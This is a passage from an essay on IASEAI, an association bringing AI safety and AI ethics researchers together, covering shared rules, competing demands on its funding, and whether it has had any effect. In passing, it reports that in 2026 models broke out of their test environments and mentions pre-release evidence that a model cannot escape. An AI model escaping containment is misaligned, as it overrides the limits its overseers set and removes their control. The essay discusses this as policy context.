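Even so, the two sides often want the same rule for different reasons. SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) reports that Mitchell, an ethics researcher, told the 2025 conference that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. People who fear loss of control could easily agree. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, also published a declaration about AI as a public good that lists Russell and Bengio alongside Crawford and Nelson.

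The two sides could also unite behind a rule that companies must prove a system is safe before releasing it. The rule could require evidence that a hiring tool doesn't discriminate and that a model can't escape. The two sides would argue about the limits, but both would gain from making the company supply the evidence.

Agreement would be harder where one side's gain is the other's loss. If IASEAI measured how much effort goes into AI safety, it would have to decide whether to include work on fairness. If it asked a government for $100 million, members would want to know how much was for studying discrimination and how much for controlling future models. It could publish separate figures and make separate requests, but it would still have to divide one conference programme and one small staff between the two.

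Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of "compartmentalised coexistence", in which both sides share a venue and hold parallel sessions but never discuss their differences. They cite IASEAI as an effort to do better. A mixed steering committee and a varied programme are weak evidence that it has succeeded, because compartmentalised coexistence would also produce both.

### Has IASEAI changed anything?

So far IASEAI has attracted members and affiliates, held two conferences, issued a call to action and produced a volume of papers. There is no public sign that a company has delayed a release or a government has written a rule because of this work. The summit that followed its first call moved away from what IASEAI had asked for.

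Events in 2026 moved closer to IASEAI's aims. The heads of several AI companies accepted the case for slowing down, and Amodei, in his essay, asked for something like Russell's barrier. But in the meantime models had broken out of their test environments and Jacob Coxon's resignation had alarmed the public, and either is a likelier cause than the association's work. Russell had also argued for safety requirements long before he helped to found IASEAI, so even if he persuaded someone, the association may have added little.

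Two years is a short time, and the first radiologists' recommendations took longer than that to have much visible effect. A body with a few staff could hardly have changed the behaviour of companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

IASEAI could measure collaboration between safety and ethics researchers sooner than other outcomes, though the people who attend its conferences are probably already more interested in collaborating than others in their fields. In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned scientists to rooms for a 90-minute session about a grant competition. Pairs who had shared a room were 75 percent more likely to apply together, though few pairs applied together whether or not they had shared a room. IASEAI could run a similar experiment at its next conference by randomly assigning safety and ethics researchers to small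 groups, then checking two years later which of them had written a paper together.
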